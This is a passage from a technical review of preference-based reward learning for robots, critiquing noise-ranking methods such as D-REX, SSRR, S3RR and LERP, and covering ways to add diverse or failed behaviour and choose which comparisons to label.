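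*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) may be the recent method closest to D-REX's ranking, though it adds no noise to the demonstrations. It learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill and defines a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that any recorded state–action pair came from the optimal policy. Expertise plays much the same role as $\beta$ in the mistake formula. Adding noise to one clone with $\beta = 0.6$ in effect creates artificial demonstrators with expertise of 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.

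Pan and colleagues have to estimate these levels. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, and alternate between scoring the pairs and updating the estimates of expertise. The recordings alone can't show which end of the resulting scale is good, so the method needs at least one answer from an expert. D-REX doesn't need this answer because it assumes that less noise is better.

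## When noise level is a poor guide to quality

Ranking trajectories by noise level is only as reliable as Brown and colleagues' assumption that more noise means lower quality. That assumption can fail in three ways, and later methods fix only some of these failures.

### How the ranking goes wrong

Equal steps of noise are not equal steps of quality, as the hopping robot showed, and this makes some labels much less reliable than others. Suppose that at noise level $\epsilon$ a policy has an expected return of

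$$\sigma(\epsilon)=\frac{1000}{1+e^{12(\epsilon-0.4)}},$$

an invented curve that starts flat, drops steeply around 0.4 and flattens out near zero. Raising the noise from 0 to 0.1 costs 18 points, but raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 costs 291. If single returns have a standard deviation of 100, a rollout at 0.1 will beat one at 0 about 45% of the time, while a rollout at 0.45 will beat one at 0.35 only 2% of the time. D-REX's loss treats both labels as equally reliable. Dropping pairs with similar noise levels, as Brown and colleagues did for the robots, only partly helps, because levels 0.7 and 1 are far apart but differ by just 26 points.

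Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) measured curves of this kind in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. They trained policies on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, then injected noise. The curves differed between tasks, but a four-parameter S-shaped curve fitted them with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. The Atari fits are weak evidence because a four-parameter curve can hardly fail to fit five noise levels. The MuJoCo fits are more convincing because they used 20 levels. However, all of these policies were fully trained, and a clone of a poor demonstrator may degrade differently.

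Noise also does little harm at an unimportant moment. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives the example of a robot that stays idle for the first two seconds, when noise matters far less than during a manoeuvre. In an extreme case, success depends on a single action that the clone always gets right and a random draw always gets wrong. Rollouts then succeed 90% of the time at a noise level of 0.1 and 70% of the time at 0.3. If we pair a rollout from each level, the less noisy one does better 27% of the time and worse 7% of the time. In the other 66% of pairs the outcomes are identical, but D-REX still labels the less noisy rollout as better.

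*PROF* (2025), which builds noisy copies of recorded trajectories, leaves the last transition unchanged because that step often decides whether the robot reached its goal. Noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

Finally, some behaviours score lower than random action. Chen and colleagues point out that a randomly controlled Half Cheetah should go roughly nowhere, while one that runs backwards scores lower. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, measured an average return of −292 for random action on this robot. Most of that is probably the penalty for torque, which comes to about 200 points over 1,000 steps of uniform random torques.

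Much worse policies do occur. *Aux-AIRL* (Cui, Liu et al., 2021) trained a Half Cheetah on a learned reward and got a return of −699. Even full torque on every joint lowers the return by only 600 points over 1,000 steps, so this robot almost certainly ran backwards. A dataset that ranges from the clone to random action contains few examples of such behaviour, so the learned reward for it may be high.

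### Replacing the ranking with a curve

Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), the method in Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, estimates how much each level of noise degrades performance and trains the reward network on those estimates.

1. Learn an initial reward and policy from the poor demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a classifier. This one has the form $e^{f(s,a)}/(e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s))$, so one can take $f$ as a reward.
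2. Run the AIRL policy with uniform random actions injected at many noise levels, and add up the initial reward along each rollout.
3. Fit a curve to these totals, $\sigma(\epsilon)=c/(1+e^{-k(\epsilon-x_0)})+y_0$, choosing the four parameters by least squares.
4. Train a new reward network so that its total over each rollout matches the curve, by minimising the average of $\big(\hat J(\tau)-\sigma(\epsilon_\tau)\big)^2$, where $\epsilon_\tau$ is the rollout's noise level.
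5. Train a policy on the new reward by reinforcement learning.

With the invented curve above, every rollout at a noise level of 0.4 would have a target of 500. Chen and colleagues trained on segments and scaled each target by the segment's length, so a 100-step segment of a 1,000-step rollout would have a target of 50.

The initial reward is unreliable for behaviour unlike the AIRL policy's own, but step 2 uses it to judge very noisy rollouts. Chen and colleagues therefore also developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise at levels up to 0.25 to some of the policy's rollouts during AIRL training and reweights the data to correct for the noise.

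SSRR accounts for the uneven spacing of quality, but not for timing. All rollouts at one noise level get the same target, even those whose random actions happened to do no harm. Scaling targets by length adds a similar error, because an idle stretch gets the same target as an equally long stretch that decides the outcome. The curve also can't rise and then fall, so it can't describe a task like Breakout, where a little noise helps a clone that would otherwise get stuck.

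### Does pairwise ranking mislead?

Chen and colleagues argue that D-REX discards useful information by using only the order of the noise levels. Levels of 0%, 1% and 100% produce the same three labels as 0%, 50% and 100%. Their Theorem 1 considers three trajectories with learned returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, in order of increasing noise, and concludes that minimising D-REX's loss gives

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

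If this held in practice, a rollout with 1% noise would land halfway between a clean rollout and a random one, which is absurd.

But the proof holds $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed and adjusts only $r_2$, while training adjusts all three. Once the order is right, widening the gaps keeps lowering the loss, even if the returns aren't evenly spaced. For example, the loss is about 300 times higher with returns of 10, 5 and 0 than with 30, 20 and 0.

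The proof also assumes that training can set each return independently, but returns are sums of rewards over states. Suppose the reward is a weight times distance, and the three rollouts cover 10, 9.9 and 0 metres. The middle return is then 99% of the highest for any positive weight, so D-REX would learn the right spacing from order alone.

The problem behind the theorem is still real. When two rollouts are nearly equal in quality, the loss rewards the network for separating them, and a flexible network may do so using a spurious feature such as jerkiness. Whether this does much damage is an empirical question.

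### What SSRR achieved

Chen and colleagues tested SSRR and D-REX on the same rollouts from three sources. Each cell in the table shows the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials, with SSRR first and D-REX second.

| Source of rollouts | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 0.883 / 0.845 | −0.050 / −0.023 | 0.649 / 0.621 |
| AIRL | 0.917 / 0.895 | 0.813 / 0.797 | 0.615 / 0.335 |
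| Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 / 0.860 | 0.940 / 0.880 | 0.970 / 0.199 |

The paper's headline comparison gives a correlation of about 0.95 for SSRR and about 0.75 for earlier work. The 0.95 is SSRR's average with Noisy-AIRL. The 0.75 seems to combine D-REX's Hopper result on AIRL rollouts with its results on cloned policies for the other two robots. D-REX normally uses cloned policies, and its average with them across all three robots is 0.48.

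Replacing the ranking with a curve made almost no difference on rollouts from a cloned policy. Changing the source of the rollouts raised both methods' results on Hopper from about zero to above 0.79. Much of the gain therefore came from better data, although the curve seems to have mattered a great deal on Ant with Noisy-AIRL.

These experiments also avoid a problem with the original D-REX tests. Chen and colleagues kept Hopper and Ant episodes running after the robot fell, because otherwise a constant reward of 1 per step would have correlated almost perfectly with the true return.

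Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2,853 on Half Cheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. Across the three tasks, that is about three times what the average demonstration earned and nearly 90% more than the D-REX policies, which earned 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For both methods, however, the researchers trained policies only on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, a choice that isn't possible on a real task, where the true reward is unknown.

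They also taught a Sawyer robot arm to hit a table-tennis ball with topspin, using five mediocre strokes that a person demonstrated by guiding the arm. The robot took speed commands, so they added between zero and eight smooth disturbances to the joint speeds instead of drawing random actions. The resulting policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, their measure of spin, was 14% higher. They report 40% more topspin, which may be the increase in downward acceleration after subtracting gravity. The policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for AIRL, but the speed and spin figures come from only ten successful strokes. The experiment shows that the approach can work on a physical robot, but without a comparison with D-REX, it doesn't show that the curve was necessary.

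### Is the S-shaped curve necessary?

Cui and colleagues, including D-REX co-author Scott Niekum, tested which steps of SSRR mattered. They used the same AIRL reward and rollouts throughout, replaced the S-shaped curve with other functions, and averaged three runs without using the true reward to select the best.

| Curve | Half Cheetah, fitted | Half Cheetah, hand-picked | Hopper, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
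| S-shaped | 1,149 | 3,376 | 1,917 |
| Straight line | 821 | 4,947 | 2,447 |
| Quadratic | 775 | 2,521 | 1,630 |
| Exponential | 476 | 2,046 | 2,529 |

The hand-picked straight line, $1-\epsilon$, was chosen without looking at any rollouts, and it had the highest average on Half Cheetah. It uses the equal spacing that Chen and colleagues consider harmful. Each curve had only three runs, and runs differed by thousands of points, so the order of the curves in the table means little, but there is no sign that the S-shape is needed.

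Regressing directly on the AIRL returns, without the curve, failed. Half Cheetah policies scored between −248 and −334, and Hopper policies did not beat the demonstrations. Cui and colleagues suggest that extrapolation depends on making reward drop steeply when noise is added, rather than on getting the shape of the drop right. That would also explain why D-REX often works even though it does not use the size of the noise. They caution that both tasks reward running faster, which is easy to extrapolate.

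The instability between runs is at least as important. A high correlation between the learned and true rewards doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the three Half Cheetah runs with fitted S-shaped curves, the correlation was always 0.95 or above, but the policies scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699.

### Making worse policies on purpose

Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression (S3RR), from Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper, replaces random actions with handicaps. It trains several AIRL policies, each with a heavier handicap than the last, and uses the handicap level in place of the noise level in SSRR's curve. A handicapped policy makes systematic mistakes, so its quality depends less on when a random action occurs.

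The researchers tried three handicaps:

- fewer demonstrations, using ten, six, three or one;
- smaller networks, with between five layers and one;
- a heavier penalty on network weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.

The results were excellent on one robot and poor on the other.

| Method | Half Cheetah correlation | Half Cheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
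| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Best demonstration | | 1,246 | | 1,559 |

The return of 8,022 on Half Cheetah is more than six times that of the best demonstration. But the comparison with SSRR is only approximate, because the SSRR returns match those in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations. The researchers again picked the learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward.

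On Ant, all three versions produced policies worse than the average demonstration, which earned 1,298. The researchers suggest that lower correlation may be the cause. That explanation doesn't seem sufficient, since the version with fewer demonstrations had a correlation of 0.941 on Ant, the same as SSRR had on Half Cheetah.

A handicap can also put policies in the wrong order, as the weight penalty shows. The AIRL policy performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. S3RR would then give its lowest target to a good policy. A handicap also doesn't guarantee behaviour worse than random, such as running backwards. Chen and colleagues concede that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. Using more levels also takes more computation, because each level needs its own AIRL run.

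### Weighting the comparisons

Huo and colleagues keep D-REX's cloned policy and ranking but change the loss. Their method is called LERP, for learning rewards with weighted preference learning. It starts from a model in which a demonstrator misjudges the reward. At each decision, the demonstrator perceives $r(s,a)+\beta g$ instead of the true $r(s,a)$, where $g$ is random and $\beta$ sets the size of the error. If $g$ follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, the demonstrator chooses actions with probability

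$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A demonstrator with larger errors has a smaller $\lambda$ and chooses more randomly.

From this model, Huo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference in value between two demonstrators that grows with the square root of the difference in $\beta$. They then carry the result over to injected noise. For noise levels $\epsilon_i>\epsilon_j$, LERP uses

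$$P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\hat J(\tau_j)-\hat J(\tau_i)}{\sqrt{\log\epsilon_i-\log\epsilon_j}}\right)}.$$

The square root is 0.23 for levels of 0.90 and 0.95, but 1.72 for levels of 0.05 and 0.95. A gap of 1 in learned return therefore gives a probability of 0.99 for the close pair and 0.64 for the distant one. The network can satisfy the close pair with a small gap but needs a much larger gap for the distant pair. This restores some information about spacing without fitting a curve for each task.

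The argument for this formula is weak. It treats an upper bound as the typical gap. In the model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas injected noise makes both equally likely. The formula also breaks down at $\epsilon=0$, where the logarithm is infinite, and the robots' noise schedule includes that level. Close pairs have the most influence at the start of training, even though they are the most likely to be mislabeled.

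Nevertheless, LERP beat D-REX on 11 of the 12 tasks that Huo and colleagues tested, which covered five robots and seven Atari games. They averaged nine trials on each task, which is a fairer measure than the best of three seeds. LERP scored 2,809 to D-REX's 1,541 on Hopper, for example, and 936 to 619 on Space Invaders. The exception was Q\*bert, where D-REX scored 27,968 and LERP 9,623. On Ant, both did worse than cloning alone.

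LERP's reward ordered 92.7% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 89.9% for D-REX. Among pairs with the most similar noise levels, LERP ordered 82.0% correctly and D-REX 76.3%. On Hopper, both rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with true returns on the noisy rollouts, but on trajectories from a better agent than the demonstrator, the correlation was −0.624 for LERP and −0.909 for D-REX. Weighting the comparisons doesn't add the behaviour missing from the noisy rollouts.

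### Demonstrators with different habits

The noise ranking becomes harder to interpret when the demonstrations mix several ways of doing a task. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) tested this in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* with demonstrations of two strategies on each of three simulated robots. On Hopper, SSRR's correlation was above 0.91 for either strategy alone but fell to 0.578 for the two together, below D-REX's 0.649. On a simple balancing task, both methods' correlations were negative when the demonstrations were mixed.

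Even with one strategy at a time, SSRR's policies no longer looked strong. On Hopper, they earned 99% and 98% of what the demonstrations earned. On Half Cheetah, one earned 172% and the other had a return of −256, despite average correlations of about 0.91. Two of SSRR's inventors belong to the group that reported these results, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain them.

REPRESENT, a new method, fits a separate noise curve for each strategy and splits the reward into a shared part for the task and a separate part for each strategy. Correlations for the shared part were between 0.929 and 0.999. However, someone has to label each demonstration with its strategy.

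### Removing labels that contradict the outcome

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, return to D-REX's noise ranking for a game of capture-the-flag between robot boats. They object that SSRR's adversarial step requires a lot of computation and tends to perform poorly on high-dimensional problems, and that choosing the shape of the curve in advance may introduce bias.

Instead, they check each label against the rollouts' results. They keep a pair only if the less noisy rollout did at least as well in both score and success, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In the earlier example of a task with one critical action, this would remove the 7% of pairs ranked in the wrong order but keep the 66% that tie, so one might want to drop those too. The check needs whole rollouts, because a short segment may not contain the event that decided the game.

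SPLASH also injects noise into choices such as "attack" or "defend", rather than into individual steering commands. Randomizing these choices is more likely to have a visible effect. SPLASH uses other techniques too, so its advantage over D-REX doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

### Checking a noise ranking before using it

A few rollouts are enough to find most of these problems. One way to check is to run the clone about ten times at each of five noise levels, from none to fully random, and have someone who doesn't know the levels compare pairs of rollouts. The thresholds below are untested rules of thumb.

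| Check | Noise ranking is safe if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rollouts against fully random ones | The clean one nearly always wins | Improve the clone or the demonstrations first |
| Neighbouring noise levels | The less noisy rollout wins at least nine times in ten | Merge levels that look alike and add levels where quality drops fastest |
| Rollouts at the same level | They are similar in quality | Drop pairs that contradict success or score, or add noise to larger decisions |
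| Number of strategies in the demonstrations | There is only one | Clone and rank each separately, then have a person compare across them |
| Behaviour worse than random action | It is implausible for this task | Record some on purpose and rank it last |

If the less noisy rollout wins 36 of 40 comparisons, its true win rate is probably between 77% and 96%. So forty comparisons are enough to detect a bad ranking, but not to confirm an excellent one. If a little noise improves the clone, the schedule should start at the noise level where the clone performs best.

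When quality falls unevenly as noise increases, merging noise levels is a sensible first step because it needs no new algorithm. LERP's weights are also easy to try. SSRR is harder to recommend because it adds an unstable training stage and its fitted curve did no better than a line chosen by hand. None of these will help if the less noisy rollout is often worse than the noisier one even when their noise levels are far apart.

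When noise level is a poor guide to quality, a person can rank the same rollouts instead. Sorting 100 rollouts with merge sort takes at most 573 comparisons. That is fewer than the 900 Christiano and colleagues used to teach a backflip, but whole rollouts take considerably longer to watch than their short clips.

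## Adding behaviour that checkpoints and noise miss

Checkpoints and noisy clones give variations on what an agent or demonstrator already does. They rarely include a robot that tumbles along the ground, or a gripper that closes a centimetre to one side of a handle, although a new policy may well do either. To add such behaviour, researchers let robots explore without a reward, force planners and policies to find different solutions, or construct failures from successful recordings. More behaviour also creates more possible comparisons than anyone can label, so choosing which ones to label becomes important.

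### Exploring before the first comparison

An untrained policy mostly twitches, so someone who compares its first clips has little to go on. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method with live comparisons, the agent therefore explores before anyone compares anything. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited,

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

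where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states visited so far. If that state is 0.1 away, the reward is −2.3, and if it is 2 away, the reward is 0.7. An agent that maximises the total spreads its visits widely, which raises an estimate of their entropy.

This phase takes about 10,000 simulator steps and no human time. Brown and colleagues used ten times as many steps to record the T-REX trajectories for each robot. In an ablation on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons, adding exploration made training faster and the final policy better. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and a script that knew the true reward did the labelling. A script can rank two clips of twitching as easily as any other pair, so the test leaves out part of the benefit exploration might have for a human labeller.

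Exploration also works for a fixed dataset. The builder can save the exploring agent's trajectories and have someone rank them with the rest. These trajectories would supply the bizarre movements that checkpoint data lack.

However, exploration seldom produces good behaviour. A steady run needs hundreds of coordinated steps, and an agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to repeat a stride that works. So most of these trajectories belong near the bottom of the ranking. The distance in the formula also depends on how the simulator represents a state. If joint speeds vary over a range ten times as wide as joint angles do, the distance mostly measures speed, and the agent can earn reward by flailing in a single posture.

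### Sending a planner by another route

A robot arm often follows a path from a planner, a program that searches for a collision-free movement from start to goal. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) used a planner that grows a tree of random movements until a branch reaches the goal. Repeated runs of such a planner can return many similar trajectories, so Jain and colleagues added obstacles that blocked the waypoints of earlier trajectories, and the planner had to find another way. They also randomised how strongly the tree grew towards the goal.

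Suppose an arm carries a knife across a table where someone is sitting, and every planned path passes 20 centimetres from that person. No ranking of these paths can show that distance from people matters. If an obstacle blocks the usual path, the planner might find one that passes 60 centimetres away. This path is probably also longer, so if people prefer it, the learned reward could favour long paths instead of safe ones. Adding a third path that is long but passes close to the person would separate the effect of length from that of distance, and a well-placed obstacle can produce such a path.

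The experiments covered 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. Experts scored 2,100 household and 1,300 checkout trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers judged the learned rankings against those scores. Jain and colleagues found that their method ranked trajectories better than hand-written preferences such as keeping a glass of water upright, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacles.

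The people who trained the robot could also add trajectories by taking hold of the arm and moving one waypoint. Jain and colleagues found this useful when the robot's best suggestions were all bad but already in the right order. Further ranking can't help then, because the pool contains no better trajectories. Correcting a waypoint also gives a clean comparison, since the two trajectories differ only around the correction.

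Planned trajectories need a model of the scene and some computing time, but no reward or training. However, a planner returns only paths that reach the goal without a collision. A dataset of only planned trajectories has no examples of spilled water or an arm striking a shelf, so the learned reward may score such accidents highly.

### Policies trained to differ

Reinforcement learning can also produce a whole set of policies that solve one task in different ways. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, use a common formulation of this problem:

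$$\max_{\Pi}\ \text{Diversity}(\Pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge\alpha J(\pi^*)\ \text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi .$$

A policy's expected features are the average features of the states it visits. The diversity of a set of policies is the average squared distance between each policy's expected features and those of the nearest other policy in the set. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how close to the best possible return every policy must stay.

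This works less well for robot arms than for walking robots. To push or flip a cube in a new way, an arm usually has to touch it at different points or in a different order, and small random changes to its actions seldom achieve that. The training algorithm finds alternatives too rarely to reinforce them, and the set can collapse into a few similar solutions. Braun and colleagues therefore search over whole trajectories first. They describe each trajectory as a smooth curve with a few control points, which they vary with an evolutionary algorithm. They then train policies on the results so that the robot can react to disturbances.

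Braun and colleagues tested this on four tasks, in which an arm guided a rod through a maze, pushed a cube, pressed a button or flipped a cube. They trained ten policies for the maze and five for each of the other tasks. Over five random seeds, their method found more diverse solutions than earlier methods without losing performance. Someone who only wants trajectories to rank could stop after the evolutionary search and skip training the policies.

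The constraint on returns is a problem for reward learning because it requires the true reward and can exclude poor behaviour that would help identify that reward. The earlier robot has features of distance and time upright, true weights of (2, 1) and a best run of (10, 10), which returns 30. With $\alpha=0.65$, each policy must return at least 19.5. This admits (7, 7), which returns 21, and the robot that slides on its side, (10, 0), which returns 20, but excludes the robot that stands still, (0, 10), which returns 10. Ranking the three admitted runs leaves about 112 degrees of possible reward directions, including (−0.5, 1), under which standing still is the best behaviour. Adding the excluded robot at the bottom of the ranking cuts this to 22 degrees.

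A set of near-optimal policies is good for close comparisons between very different behaviours but leaves out failures. Lowering $\alpha$ would include some of them. A builder without the true reward could also use a draft of the learned reward in the constraint, which would produce policies that all score well under the draft but behave differently. If the draft has an exploitable flaw, one of these policies might well exploit it, and a person could then rank its trajectories last. This seems a promising way to find gaps in a dataset, but it is untested here.

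Dropping the constraint brings back the failures, sometimes too many of them. Skill discovery methods train a set of policies without any task reward, so that each policy can be identified by the states it visits. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) warn in *Controlled Diversity with Preference* that many of the resulting skills are useless or dangerous, such as a cooking robot learning to harm people with a kitchen knife. Their method fits a reward to human comparisons and looks for diverse skills only in states where this reward exceeds a threshold. It then collects new trajectories from these skills, gathers more comparisons and repeats the process.

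This is a sensible way to get useful skills, but it can bias the data for learning a reward. If an early version of the reward wrongly scores some region low, the agent stops going there, and no later comparison corrects the mistake. The opposite error is less serious, because the agent will visit an overrated region and a person can mark it down. When the behaviour is safe to produce, as in a simulator, a dataset should therefore include some trajectories from outside the preferred region.

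### Choosing which pairs to label

All these additions enlarge the pool of possible comparisons. A thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to label. A common way to choose pairs is to train several reward networks on the same labels, each from a different random start, and pick the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. The labeller then judges pairs whose ranking the existing labels leave uncertain. This takes extra computation but no extra human time.

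Bıyık discusses two other criteria, volume removal and mutual information. Volume removal favours comparisons expected to eliminate the largest share of the remaining reward functions. Mutual information, also called expected information gain, measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about which reward function is right. The two criteria can differ sharply when labels are noisy.

Let $p_w$ be the probability that trajectory A beats trajectory B according to the reward with weights $w$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_w$ over the rewards that are still plausible. If the answer is A, each reward keeps a share $p_w$ of its weight in the average, so the total loses $1-\bar p$. If the answer is B, the total loses $\bar p$. The expected loss is therefore $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The information gain is

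$$H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big],$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The table applies these formulas, and the variance of $p_w$ as a measure of disagreement, to four invented pairs.

| What the plausible rewards predict for A | Expected volume removed | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50%, because A and B are identical | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
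| Half say 60%, half say 40% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| All say 95% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish the first three pairs, although comparing two identical trajectories halves every reward's weight and so teaches nothing. Disagreement and information gain both pick the third pair, on which the rewards make confident and opposite predictions. Volume removal avoids this problem when labels are error-free, because an answer then eliminates whole reward functions and an identical pair eliminates none.

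All three criteria score one pair at a time, but it is convenient to give a labeller dozens of pairs at once. The highest-scoring pairs are often near-copies of each other, and after the first answer the others are worth little. One of Bıyık's remedies uses determinantal point processes, which favour sets of items that are individually valuable but dissimilar. For two candidates with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $\rho$, the probability of selecting both is proportional to

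$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

Suppose the best candidate has a score of 1. A runner-up with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.99 to it gives a product of 0.016, while one with a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.35. So the second pair, though less uncertain, is about 21 times as likely to join the batch.

Selecting comparisons carefully has often brought little benefit. In *PEBBLE*, choosing them by uncertainty beat random choice on the four-legged robot but not on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. Random choice is hard to beat when the pool is small and most pairs are informative. It should do worse when the pool contains thousands of near-duplicate recordings and a few failures, but selection can't help if the pool lacks the behaviour you need.

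### Comparisons about behaviour the policy never shows

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) give another reason why uncertain comparisons may not help. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that the most uncertain pairs often concern behaviour that the agent no longer shows, a problem they call query–policy misalignment. Labelling these pairs improves the reward in places the policy rarely visits, so the policy's training hardly changes.

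Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 square as quickly as possible, moving up to 1 unit along each axis at every step. They ran PEBBLE on this task with comparisons chosen either at random or by disagreement, and plotted the chosen segments against the places the current policy visited. Under both rules, the segments typically lay outside that area. A third rule, which chose only recent segments, led to much faster learning.

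Random choice rarely selects segments from the current policy. After 500 attempts, the ten most recent trajectories make up 2% of the recordings, so two randomly drawn segments both come from those ten only about once in 2,500 draws. Choosing segments by disagreement can be even worse, because reward networks tend to disagree about unusual states, and a clumsy early policy may have visited many of those.

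Hu and colleagues address this by drawing comparisons at random from the ten most recent trajectories, using a single reward network instead of an ensemble. They also take half of the policy's training steps from these trajectories and cut 20 shorter pairs out of every labelled pair. With equal numbers of comparisons, their method did better on all six simulated walking, running and standing tasks than PEBBLE and SURF, a later method that adds the network's own confident predictions to the labels. Their method also did better on three robot-arm tasks, although those results varied more between runs. Each result averages five runs, and a script labelled all the comparisons using the true reward.

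The choice of comparisons explains only part of this gain. When the researchers added their changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent comparisons helped on their own, but the full gain also required the changed mix of training steps. In a more direct test, they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the entire history and kept everything else the same. Performance fell in both cases. When labels are scarce, using some of them on old behaviour seems wasteful.

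How recently a behaviour was recorded is only a proxy for its relevance to the current policy. An old recording of a robot getting to its feet may still show exactly how the current policy gets up. *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore selects comparisons by how likely the recorded behaviour is under the current policy, so an old segment stays in the pool if the agent would still behave that way.

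A builder could also combine relevance with the earlier criteria by first discarding pairs that the current policy is unlikely to produce, then scoring the rest by information gain, and then using a determinantal point process to select a diverse batch. The relevance filter comes first because a shortlist chosen by information gain alone may contain no relevant pairs.

This may apply less to a dataset that someone ranks before training any policy, because there is no current policy to match and the eventual policy may pass through many kinds of behaviour on its way to good performance. A reward that is accurate only around one stage would be a poor guide at the others. Hu and colleagues' results suggest this problem. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, their agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the comparisons ended. On the crossing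 task, their learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true one, which can help the agent in training but make the reward less suitable for reuse.

Their method does keep all its old labels, so by the end it has comparisons from every stage of training, much like a checkpoint dataset. But the two sides of each comparison come from roughly the same time, so nobody compares an early crawl with a late run. The network has to infer which is better from a chain of intermediate comparisons. A fixed dataset can include these distant pairs directly, and they are usually easy to label.

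The most useful lesson for a fixed dataset may be to build it in two rounds:

1. Rank a first set of trajectories and fit a draft reward.
2. Train a policy on the draft reward and save checkpoints along the way.
3. Have someone rank rollouts from these checkpoints together with some of the original trajectories.
4. Refit the reward to all the comparisons and train the final policy from scratch.

Making these checkpoints doesn't require the true reward, which removes the main objection to using checkpoint data. They also show how a policy exploits the draft reward's mistakes. If the draft reward gives sliding along the ground a high score, the second round will contain a lot of sliding, which a person can rank low. The second round requires one more training run and another batch of labels. Correcting one mistake may expose another, so two rounds make a good policy more likely but don't guarantee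 one.

### Failures made from successful recordings

Collections of robot video have the opposite bias from exploration data. People who record demonstrations usually want to train a policy by imitation, so they discard failed attempts. The remaining videos show cups arriving on shelves and drawers opening, but rarely show a cup falling. A reward model trained on them may learn to give a high score to any smooth movement near a cup.

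Several recent reward models, including *ReWiND* (2025), *RoboReward* (2026) and *Robometer* (2026), address this by turning successes into artificial failures. These models take a video and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and estimate the robot's progress. There are at least three ways to make an artificial failure from a successful recording.

Playing part of a recording backwards creates an example of lost progress. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. If the video plays frames 1 to 70 and then reverses to frame 40, the correct progress rises to 0.7 and falls to 0.4. The result looks like a robot that nearly reaches the sink and then carries the cup away.

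Reversal is useless for a reward that scores each state separately. A clip and its reverse contain the same states, so they have the same total reward $\sum_t \hat r(s_t)$. The Bradley–Terry probability stays at 0.5 whatever the network learns, and the pair has no effect on training. For reversal to help, the reward must depend on the order of the states. For example, it can score each step by the change in estimated progress, $\hat r(s_t,s_{t+1})=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t)$. A clip whose estimated progress rises from 0.2 to 0.9 then earns 0.7, and its reverse earns −0.7.

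**Cutting the video short.** In the first 60 frames, the robot carries the cup towards the sink but never puts it down, so the complete recording should rank above this clip. But the recording is also longer, so giving every frame the same positive reward would produce the correct ranking. Repeating the clip's last frame until both videos are equally long prevents this, but then every failure ends with a still image, which the model can learn to penalise instead. It is safer to compare segments of equal length from different parts of the recording, or to train on the estimated progress instead of a ranking.

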